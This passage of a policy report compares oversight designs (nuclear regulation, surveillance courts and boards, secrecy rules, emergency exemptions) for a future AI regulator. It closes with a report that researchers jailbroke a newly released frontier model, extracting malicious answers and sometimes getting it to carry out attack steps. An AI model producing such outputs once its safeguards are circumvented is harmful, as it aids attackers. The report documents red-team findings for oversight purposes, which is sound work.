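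The safety committee also loses its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. The NRC will no longer have to send it licence renewals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee had nine members over the past year and that the rule sets a minimum of seven. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. Routine renewals may not be the best use of the committee's limited time, but reviewing research is how a committee like this would notice that nobody was testing emergency cooling.

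The NRC has lost staff at an unusually high rate. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs from an agency that had fewer than 3,000 employees in 2025. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". Deadlines are harder to meet safely with fewer experienced reviewers, and senators at the hearing asked about skipped steps.

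The NRC has approved some projects quickly. On 29 May 2025 it approved a larger version of a small reactor by the developer NuScale, less than two years after accepting the application, and that July it cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to return to operation. Both reviews began before Trump's order, so they are better evidence of the agency's earlier efforts to speed up than of the order's effects. The NRC can also still choose to take longer. In November The Vanguard USA reported that it had extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027.

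### Was licensing the obstacle?

Supporters of the orders have good evidence that licensing was slow and expensive. NuScale said its first design application required more than $500 million and two million hours of work, and the NRC took about three and a half years to review it. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, waited nearly four years for their licences. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, complained in 2025 about wasting time on permits and "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

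Trump's order also argues that slow licensing can cause harm that a safety regulator can easily overlook. If a nuclear plant doesn't open, people get their electricity from something else, and pollution from fossil fuels harms them too, so a regulator that counts only the accidents it prevents will be too cautious.

The most quoted figures are less convincing. The order says that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, and that only two reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a similar claim by the American Action Forum, a think tank, that the NRC has approved only two plants under its 1989 framework. That figure makes sense only as a count of reactors built, because the NRC licensed 14 new reactors at eight sites between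 2012 and 2018, and companies finished only the two at Vogtle.

Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before Three Mile Island, and cancelled many of their earlier orders. The NRC granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. At Vogtle, construction took more than a decade after the NRC issued the licences, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Licensing was costly, but when companies abandoned projects they already had licences for, it was mostly for other reasons.

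The complaint is strongest for small reactors. An application that costs hundreds of millions of dollars adds little to the price of a $30 billion plant but could bankrupt a company that wants to sell one-megawatt units. Similarly, a fixed testing cost would be minor for an AI company that spends billions on a model but prohibitive for a small laboratory, so an AI overseer would need to scale its requirements with a model's capabilities.

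A lack of staff also caused some of the delay at the AEC. Between 1965 and 1970, its licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about one year to more than 18 months. Trump's order now allows 18 months for a decision on both building and operating a reactor, while the administration plans to shrink the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

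### What separation protected

Separating promotion from regulation protected the safety judgement from people in the same agency who wanted the reactor built. After 1975, no commissioner had to choose between a safety doubt and a development programme he also ran, as Vance had to in 1956, and nobody could move the regulator's research money to the fast breeder.

The 1974 act gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission much less protection against pressure from outside the agency than from within it. Trump could dismiss a commissioner and involve White House officials in rewriting the commission's rules. Congress could require the commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power too. The Energy Department could approve test reactors itself, because the act had left it that power.

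The United States has not yet given AI oversight even the degree of independence that nuclear regulation gained in 1974. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell their technology abroad. The National Security Agency, which decides which models the voluntary testing scheme covers, has its own uses for powerful models. A law creating a separate agency to oversee AI would remove these conflicts, but it would also have to specify who approves models built for the Pentagon and whether that approval would later allow a developer to sell them to the public.

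The 1957 reforms have held up better than the commissioners' job security, because Congress wrote the safety committee's specific duties into law. The NRC can limit the committee to the work the law requires, but it cannot abolish the committee or stop it from reviewing the licence applications the law assigns to it. Only Congress can reduce those duties, and a bill to put Trump's instructions on the committee into law has passed the House and is waiting in the Senate.

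## Overseers that work inside official secrecy

The Atomic Energy Commission lost the public's trust over core cooling partly because its own scientists had to answer critics' questions at an open hearing in 1972. Intelligence agencies rarely face such questions. Their overseers work under the same secrecy rules as the agencies, and the executive branch writes and applies those rules.

The agency's staff know whose messages they collected and searched, while an overseer mostly learns what the staff choose to report or what it thinks to ask for.

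The executive branch also decides who gets the security clearance needed to read the files. In 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's own lawyers, tried to examine their role in approving a secret warrantless wiretapping programme. President George W. Bush refused to clear the investigators, and the office closed its inquiry. The inquiry resumed only in late 2007, after a new attorney general took over and Bush granted the clearances. A lawsuit would have had little chance, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1988 that clearances are largely up to the executive.

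Finally, the government decides what the overseer may publish. The Federal Reserve in 1951 and the Bundesbank in 1997 won their disputes by telling the public what was happening, but an official who did the same with classified material could go to prison.

Much of this secrecy has good reasons. Publishing a list of surveillance targets would warn them, and agencies tell more to overseers they trust to keep quiet. How much an overseer can achieve under these conditions depends a lot on its powers, as the records of an American advisory board and an American court show.

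### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties while the government expanded its surveillance. Congress created one in December 2004 and put it in the Executive Office of the President. The president could remove any of its five members at will.

In 2007 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board let the White House review the draft of its first report to Congress. Officials made more than 200 changes, and most members were willing to accept them. Lanny Davis, the only Democrat, resigned in protest that May. The White House called the editing routine because the board was part of the president's office. That was a fair reading of the 2004 law, so Congress changed the law within three months of his resignation.

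The 2007 act made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. All five members needed the Senate's approval and served staggered six-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. Congress also deleted the clause that had them serve at the president's pleasure. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the board then had no members until August 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. A full-time chairman, David Medine, arrived only in May 2013. An empty board causes a government little political trouble because it has no members who could complain.

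Days after Medine started, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. The board reviewed two of the programmes revealed in the documents, and its reports had very different effects.

The first programme collected records of who had telephoned whom for most calls in the United States. In January 2014 three of the five members concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, did not authorise the programme and that it should end. Among the cases that officials cited as successes, they found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015.

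The second programme was surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans. In July 2014 the board unanimously found the core of the programme lawful and valuable. It warned that some parts came close to being unconstitutional, including searches of the collected messages for particular Americans, but only two members wanted to require court approval for those searches. The agencies adopted many of the board's recommendations, and Congress renewed the programme in 2018. By 2023 a majority of the board wanted court approval, but in 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement by a vote of 212 to 212.

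The board could not order anything in either case, and both laws had expiry dates that forced Congress to vote. An appeals court had also ruled against the telephone programme in May 2015, so the board was not the only reason it ended. The clearest difference between the two programmes was how useful the members found them. Officials could no longer tell Congress that the telephone records were indispensable once people with clearances had checked the cases and disagreed. On Section 702, the same kind of check supported the agencies.

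### The dismissals and the lost quorum

On 21 January 2025 the White House asked the Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by email to resign within two days, and dismissed those who did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Three Democrats lost their seats, which left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs three members to act.

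Its staff kept working, and in spring 2026, with Congress about to vote on renewing Section 702, they published a long report on the programme. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that favours renewal, summarises the report's findings that the FBI complied with the latest search rules 98.5% of the time and that almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from the programme. The post describes one part of the report as "somewhat opaque" because of classification.

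The staff may well have been right on the facts, but a staff report has no votes or dissents. Disagreement among the members had been the most useful thing Congress got from the board on warrants. In 2023 lawmakers could read why three members wanted a court involved and two did not.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The statute does not mention removal, so they had to argue that Congress had protected them by implication. Judge Reggie Walton agreed in May 2025. He inferred the protection from the board's structure and function, according to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors*. He wrote that unlimited dismissal would make the members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

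Six weeks later an appeals court suspended his order, which is still the latest substantive ruling in the case. The three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) reasoned that a statute must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials. Courts had inferred a limit only for bodies that decide cases, and this board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten also objected that without them the board had no quorum and could not do its statutory work. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had let dismissals at other agencies stand during the lawsuits despite similar arguments.

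The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided the Federal Trade Commission case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). A panel heard argument on 17 November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that the members' lawyer pointed to the 2007 changes, when Congress moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a key clause. No decision was public by early December.

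The Supreme Court's ruling helps the board's members a little, because it left open whether bodies without executive power must answer to the president, and a board that only gives advice could well be one. The statute is a bigger problem for them. In 2007 Congress removed the words that let the president dismiss members at will, but it never added a sentence saying that he could not, which would have been easy to do then.

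### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Unlike the board, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can refuse government requests, and the president cannot dismiss its judges. Congress created it in 1978, after investigations had uncovered decades of domestic spying. The chief justice chooses eleven sitting federal trial judges, who serve on the court for up to seven years. They keep their lifetime appointments while they serve, so they do not lose their jobs if they anger the government.

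For an individual wiretap, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court instead approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, including the rules for searching collected messages, and agencies then choose targets without returning to a judge, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

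Normally only the government's lawyers appear before the court. The target does not know about the case, so nobody challenges the evidence or offers another reading of the law.

The court's approval rate, which critics often cite, makes the judges look more compliant than they are. From 1979 to 2012 the court received more than 33,900 applications and refused 11. But the government usually sends a draft about a week ahead, the court's staff lawyers raise problems, and the government changes or drops the application before the court can refuse it. In 2013 Judge Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantially after the court's questions. Official statistics later began to reflect such changes. In 2017 the court handled 1,614 applications, refused 26 completely and 50 in part, and modified the orders in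 another 391, so it altered or refused about 29% of them.

Judges can correct only what they can see, so a high rate of changes does not prove that the system works. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four. Walton said in 2013 that the court had to rely on the government's account and could not investigate violations on its own.

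Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside advocates with security clearances. A judge is supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. When Congress widened the use of Section 702 to vet people entering the country, an advocate warned the court that vetting could expose Americans' identities. The NSA now generally passes on an American's details in vetting only if they are needed to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and probably contain significant foreign intelligence. Before 2015, nobody taking part in the court's proceedings would have had a reason to propose such limits. The Volokh Conspiracy complains that they may be "overkill", since an American's link to a smuggler could matter at the border.

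### Two rulings that found violations

In October 2011 Judge John Bates ruled on the part of Section 702 that takes messages from internet cables. The NSA had been collecting bundles of messages that, by its estimate, included tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. This had gone on for years before the NSA told the court about it that May. Bates noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

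Bates held that the NSA's rules for handling these messages violated the statute and the Constitution, and gave the government 30 days to fix them or stop. The NSA separated out the riskiest material and agreed to delete it after two years rather than five. Bates approved the new rules in November. The opinion did not become public until August 2013, after Snowden's disclosures and a lawsuit.

According to an April 2022 court opinion, published the following year, FBI agents had wrongly searched the Section 702 database more than 278,000 times, including for people arrested at the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a personal newsletter by Locke Step, describes this briefly. The court again let the programme continue, relying on changes the FBI had made or promised, such as requiring a lawyer's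 approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law.

The number of searches then fell sharply:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' information |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | about 57,000 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The last rise is about a third, although the intelligence director's office said the number had "slightly increased", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The fall also looks less certain than the table suggests. FBI agents had a tool that let them filter results down to particular people, and the Justice Department did not originally treat its use as a separate search but has since decided that it should.

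The court got these changes because the government needs its approval every year. In both cases, though, the court relied on the executive branch to report its own violations, and the programme was corrected without interruption.

The court does sometimes refuse. In January 2025 it rejected a proposed use of a surveillance technique under a different part of the act because it did not meet the law's requirements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the opinion in July with parts blacked out (ODNI, 2025).

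### Section 702 after its expiry date

Congress had set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. On 17 March the court approved it for another year. The public learned this from a Bloomberg Law article based on three anonymous sources, *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the court had found major compliance problems. The campaign group Demand Progress (2026) claimed the government had kept no audit trail of the searches in question.

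Lawmakers therefore had to vote on a programme that a court had just criticised in a ruling most of them had not read. Congress postponed the expiry to June, and Wyden tried to use the delay to get the ruling published. Tom Cotton, the Senate committee's chairman, blocked his attempt to write that requirement into the extension, according to The American Prospect (2026). The committee's leaders then asked the administration to release the ruling within 15 days, but the request was not binding and the administration did not release it in that time.

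On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. Six days later the House rejected even a three-week extension. Locke Step writes that Democrats would not vote for an extension while Bill Pulte, the housing regulator who had accused Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, was acting intelligence director, and that 19 Republicans objected to the lack of a warrant requirement.

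The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued because the act lets agencies keep collecting until the court's latest approval expires on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who now holds the intelligence post, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in the communications collected. It also reports his warning that companies might stop complying if Congress waited. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to renew the law, warning that delay would put Americans' lives at risk.

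The law gave Clayton's office 180 days to release the March ruling, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. The deadline passed on 13 September, and the group requested the ruling in October. The office agreed to expedite the request but then stopped replying, and the group sued on 24 November. Rijo (2026) gives these dates in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Another court had already ordered the Justice Department to give the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, its records of Section 702 violations. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the FBI planned its first release, of 128 pages, for 15 August, two months after the vote that the records might have influenced.

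The office that is late in publishing the ruling is also asking Congress for the renewal, so it gains from the delay whatever its reasons. The government may have a good reason to withhold parts of the ruling, and the courts may yet agree that it does.

The FBI has also closed the office that monitored its compliance with Section 702, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). In the same article Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee in January, says he has seen no evidence of abuse and calls Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme. His view deserves some weight because he has access to secrets that the programme's critics lack. He also urged Republicans to renew the law before his own party takes control of Congress, because Democrats would pass a "very different" version.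 By mid-November negotiators had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants.

The expiry date worked as Congress intended in one respect, because it made the government come back and ask for renewal. But the court's approval outlived the law, so the lapse on 12 June had very little effect on the agencies and left Congress with little of its leverage.

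### Three other designs

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has overseen safety at American nuclear weapons plants since 1989. It can recommend changes but not order them, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. The plants do some of the government's most secret work, but the board publishes most of its findings, including regular reports from its staff at the sites. It can do this because a cracked pipe or a missed inspection can usually be described without revealing a weapon's design.

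In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the board's access, letting the department withhold draft documents. The order also ended the board's say over facilities where an accident would endanger workers but not the public outside the site. The department argued that it was clarifying the two bodies' roles. The board objected that the statute entitled it to whatever it considered necessary, and it held public hearings on the order. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to give the board "prompt and unfettered access", and the department replaced its order the next year. The board prevailed even though it had no power to compel the department. Because the dispute was about access, members could explain it in public without disclosing secrets, and Congress could decide it without a classified briefing.

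Britain uses a "double lock" for its most intrusive surveillance warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs the warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency a warrant can take effect at once, but the commissioner must rule within three working days. Removing a commissioner requires a vote in both houses of Parliament, except in cases such as a criminal conviction. The commissioner's office also inspects the agencies afterwards.

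The second lock, a commissioner's approval of warrants, also depends on facts supplied by the agency. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, disclosed that it had not been storing and deleting intercepted data as the law required. The chief commissioner, Adrian Fulford, called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful" and said that commissioners would not have approved the warrants had they known. A tribunal later found that the failings, which inspections had not caught, went back to 2014.

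In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, and that a court-like body had to supervise its bulk surveillance. The Independent Control Council, created in response, began work in 2022. A parliamentary committee elects six experienced federal judges to its court-like panel for a single 12-year term. The judges approve surveillance measures in advance, and the council has its own budget and staff.

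The ruling also dealt with a loophole that American rules largely leave open. Intelligence services share material on condition that the recipient shows it to nobody else, and agencies had used this condition to keep the material from their overseers. The court required the BND to arrange its cooperation so that a foreign partner's secrecy could not block supervision. A German government with an ordinary majority could rewrite the council's rules, but returning to unsupervised surveillance would require defying the court or amending the constitution. This is stronger protection than the Bundesbank's independence had before the euro.

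### When an AI test result is a secret

An AI overseer would face the same problem as soon as it found something important. A test that shows a model breaking into a power company's control system also shows an attacker how to do it. A detailed record of how a model helped with a dangerous virus could also be dangerous.

American law treats such findings differently depending on their subject and who produced them. Information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. For most other subjects, President Obama's 2009 order on classification let officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. The order covered weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in security-related systems, which would include many biological and cyber findings. It forbade officials to classify information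 to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can seldom prove that motive.

Who pays for a test affects who can hide the result. Officials would have difficulty classifying the findings of a private evaluator working on its own account, but if it did the same work under an NSA contract, they could classify the findings as soon as they received them. Government funding is the usual remedy for an overseer that depends too much on industry, but it also makes secrecy easier.

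The current American scheme is one of the more secretive, with classified benchmarks controlled by the NSA. The NSA has expertise in cyberattacks, but it also carries them out. A model that finds unknown flaws in foreign systems is a danger that a regulator should limit, and the NSA may also want to use it. Nobody outside the government could tell which consideration had decided a case.

Some secrecy would be necessary under any design. Elham Tabassi, formerly the chief AI adviser at the standards institute NIST, points out on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* that a benchmark becomes a training target once developers have to pass it (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the pass mark, the date of the test or the result, which a developer cannot train a model to memorise.

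In the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose a way to divide the material. Nguyen was previously the NSA's chief AI officer. The article responds to plans for an industry-funded testing body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. They note that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI testing body soon would. The body would also become a target for spies, because it would have early access to every leading laboratory's models.

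They see a danger in both directions. If the security agencies take over, the body becomes what they call an intelligence-community "subsidiary". If it keeps them out, it may miss capabilities that an adversary then finds first. Their answer is to agree the rules for classified work before the first classified finding, with three levels of disclosure:

- ratings that anyone can read
- detailed findings that go only to the laboratory
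- classified details of dangerous capabilities

A small group of cleared intelligence staff would tell the testers what adversaries are trying to do, to keep the tests realistic, but the government would not write the tests. The proposal would settle all this from the first day because "national-security designations expand when left undefined".

Suppose a model learns to break into a widely used type of hospital equipment. The public would see the model's rating in the highest cyber category. The laboratory would get the transcripts it needed to retrain the model. Only cleared officials and, ideally, the equipment's manufacturer would see the flaw.

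Under this arrangement officials can no longer use one dangerous part of a result as a reason to keep all of it secret. The weak point is that the article does not specify who assigns each finding to a level. If an intelligence official does, the ratings will be public only until one becomes awkward. The White House made more than 200 changes to a draft in 2007 with only the right to review it. A publication deadline is not enough, because the government can let it pass and wait for someone to sue, as the missing surveillance ruling shows. The overseer would be safer if it could publish the rating itself, without prior review, and the government had to ask a judge to stop it.

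Testers who need classified intelligence can also lose access to it if the government denies them clearances, as it did to the Justice Department's investigators in 2006. The body should therefore be able to test and rate a model using only its own unclassified methods, and use the agencies' information to improve those methods.

The public might also misread the ratings. Tabassi warned that people take "passed" to mean "safe", even though a test covers only what someone thought to measure. Publishing a rating without its evidence makes this worse, because readers cannot see what the testers left out. The safety board for weapons plants avoids much of this problem by publicly describing its methods and doubts and withholding only details of the weapons.

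Nguyen, speaking on the podcast, was more worried about a security failure. He argued that if adversaries used American models in a serious attack, the security agencies would demand the power to decide, and a testing body that had left them out would not survive its first crisis. This is a strong argument for giving the agencies a defined role early, but it also means that Nguyen, who knows them well, predicts they would override independent oversight after such an attack.

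He added that the current process covers only cyber capabilities, so a biological surprise would force officials to improvise. He suggested a rapid response team of evaluators and academics who could independently assess a claim about a biological threat and explain it to the press. For cyber, the Council on Foreign Relations proposal may already be late, because the NSA has classified benchmarks and would have to agree to give up some control of the results. No agency yet has that position in biology, so an agreement there would be much easier to reach now than after the first alarming test.

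## National-security exemptions and emergency orders

Unlike secrecy, which keeps an overseer from learning what a government is doing, an exemption clause lets officials set a rule aside openly. How easily officials can abuse the clause depends on who makes the national-security finding, what that person or body has to show, how long the exemption lasts, whether the public can read it and whether a court can review it.

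No U.S. federal law regulates frontier AI closely enough to need an exemption clause, so the best American evidence on how such clauses are used comes from environmental and energy law. The Trump administration has relied on three of them in those fields far more than earlier administrations did.

### Three American clauses

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act concerns limits on toxic air pollutants such as mercury. The Endangered Species Act's defence exemption covers federal projects that could harm a protected species. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run in an emergency.

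| Clause | Who decides | What they must find | Time limit | Publication | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | President | The technology to meet a standard is unavailable, and an exemption serves national security | Two years, renewable | Report to Congress | The clause provides none, and the usual statute for challenging agencies does not cover the president |
| Endangered Species Act | Defence secretary | National security requires the exemption | None | The committee that grants it meets in public | The act's review provision does not mention defence exemptions |
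| Federal Power Act | Energy secretary | An emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power | 90 days if the order conflicts with environmental law, renewable without limit | The department publishes its orders but need not give notice first | Appeals court, after a request that the department reconsider |

No earlier president is known to have used the Clean Air Act clause. In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up an email address where companies could ask for exemptions. In April Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from a 2024 rule that tightened limits on mercury and other toxic metals. Later that year he exempted chemical plants, medical sterilisers, coke ovens and others.

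The coal exemptions show how loosely a president can read the two conditions. The stricter limits were not due to apply until July 2027, and the exemptions run for two years from then, so there was no immediate danger to avert. Trump declared that the technology did not exist in a commercially viable form, but the EPA had concluded in 2024 that it did and that most plants already met the new limit on soot. Environmental groups sued, but they have to show that the president exceeded his powers, which is much harder than showing that an agency misjudged the evidence.

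The Endangered Species Act lets a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad" because its vote can doom a species, grant exemptions. The committee normally has to weigh a project's benefits against the alternatives, but it must grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds that national security requires one. On 31 March 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such a finding, the committee met for the first time in more than 30 years and voted in public to exempt oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico. The Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf, and perhaps 50 survive.

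### The coal plant in Michigan

Congress passed section 202(c) in 1935 with wartime power shortages in mind. According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the Energy Department used it 21 times between 1977 and 2024, each time for a short crisis such as a hurricane or extreme cold, and 61 times in the two years to autumn 2026. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Benesch, counts more than 40 orders and extensions since May 2025 that delayed the retirement of power plants.

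Consumers Energy planned to close the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan at the end of May 2025. A week before that date, the US Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. The government argued that the region risked outages and that data centres needed more power, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency’*. The department issued another order when the first expired, and by May 2026 the Michigan Attorney General was contesting the fifth.

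The states are the overseers here because the Federal Power Act leaves them to decide which power plants their people need. The emergency clause is the Energy Department's only direct authority over electricity generation.

On 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the first order. Judge Cornelia Pillard defined an emergency as a risk to the grid that calls for an immediate federal response, and held that the department must first find that the state will not act in time. The government's evidence did not meet this test, because the reliability report it relied on also found that the region had adequate resources to meet peak demand. The court added that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

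The challenge succeeded because the statute uses a word that judges can test against facts and lets opponents take their case to an appeals court. "Necessary for national security" is much harder to test against facts.

Even so, the ruling came more than a year after the first order had expired. The plant ran throughout, at a cost of $259 million that Consumers Energy wants its customers to pay. The ruling did not require the plant to close immediately. The department had also let the legal deadline pass without answering the requests to reconsider, which delayed the case without requiring it to defend its reasons. A 90-day limit is a weak check if the official can renew the order faster than a court can review it.

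### European exclusions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor operates them. The exemption is automatic, so nobody has to make, publish or renew a finding to rely on it. EU legislators had limited room to narrow it because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

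Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a company sells the same system to the public and to a defence ministry, the act still covers it, and a military system comes under the act once a police force adopts it. A European government therefore cannot use this article to exempt a commercial product from the rules, whereas Trump exempted coal plants from the mercury limits.

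The main weakness of the EU AI Act's military exemption is that outsiders may never learn that it has been claimed. A ministry or its supplier decides whether a system's purpose is exclusively military and does not have to tell the EU AI Office, whereas an American exemption leaves a signed document that can be challenged. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about stored telephone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. A judge could therefore reject a false claim, but only if somebody found out about the system and sued.

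The AI Act treats emergencies in civilian AI more carefully. Under Article 46, a national regulator can allow a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. The permission lasts only while the assessment continues, and the Commission and other member states have 15 days to object. Because the regulator grants the exemption, the decision is made by people who know the risk.

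The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Governments need not apply the convention to activities "related to" protecting their national security, a far broader phrase than the EU AI Act's "exclusively". National defence is outside the convention altogether. Security activities should still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, but each government judges for itself whether it qualifies for the exclusion, and the convention has no court of its own. Citizens of the organisation's member states can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights about a violation of their rights.

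### The limits American courts have set

A president may also claim an emergency power that Congress never granted. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that a steel shortage would endanger American troops in Korea. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, and the steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

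Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case, which ranks a president's power by what Congress has done. The power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress's expressed will. Jackson also wrote that the founders suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

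Under this ranking, even a vague exemption clause can greatly strengthen a president's power to override an AI overseer. Suppose Congress created an overseer and said nothing about exemptions. A president who released a model after the overseer had refused it would be acting where his power is weakest. If the statute let him set aside a refusal whenever national security required it, he would be acting where his power is greatest, and his opponents could dispute only his finding that national security required the release.

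The Court applied a similar limit to emergency statutes on 20 February 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the justices ruled six to three that "regulate" does not include the power to impose tariffs, so they did not need to decide whether the emergency was real.

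Chief Justice Roberts also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise a power of great economic importance. Only two justices joined him on that point, and the other three in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The doctrine is therefore a weaker basis for challenging other emergency measures than one might infer from the result.

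On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new global tariff under a 1974 trade law that limits such tariffs to 150 days. The ruling still constrained him, because the law he had used before had no time limit. But an official who holds several overlapping powers can lose one in court and continue under another.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government first used export controls to restrict a particular frontier model in June 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days earlier. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, and only a limited group of customers had access to it.

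Two teams soon reported ways to get around Fable 5's safeguards, or jailbreak it. On 9 June Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had extracted malicious answers within hours and, after two more days, had sometimes made the model carry out several steps of an attack. Amazon's researchers also obtained information that attackers could use. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. It is unclear how much the British result influenced the US government.

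David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei declined. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It called the risk minor, said that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same flaw, and warned that the government's standard would halt every lab's releases.

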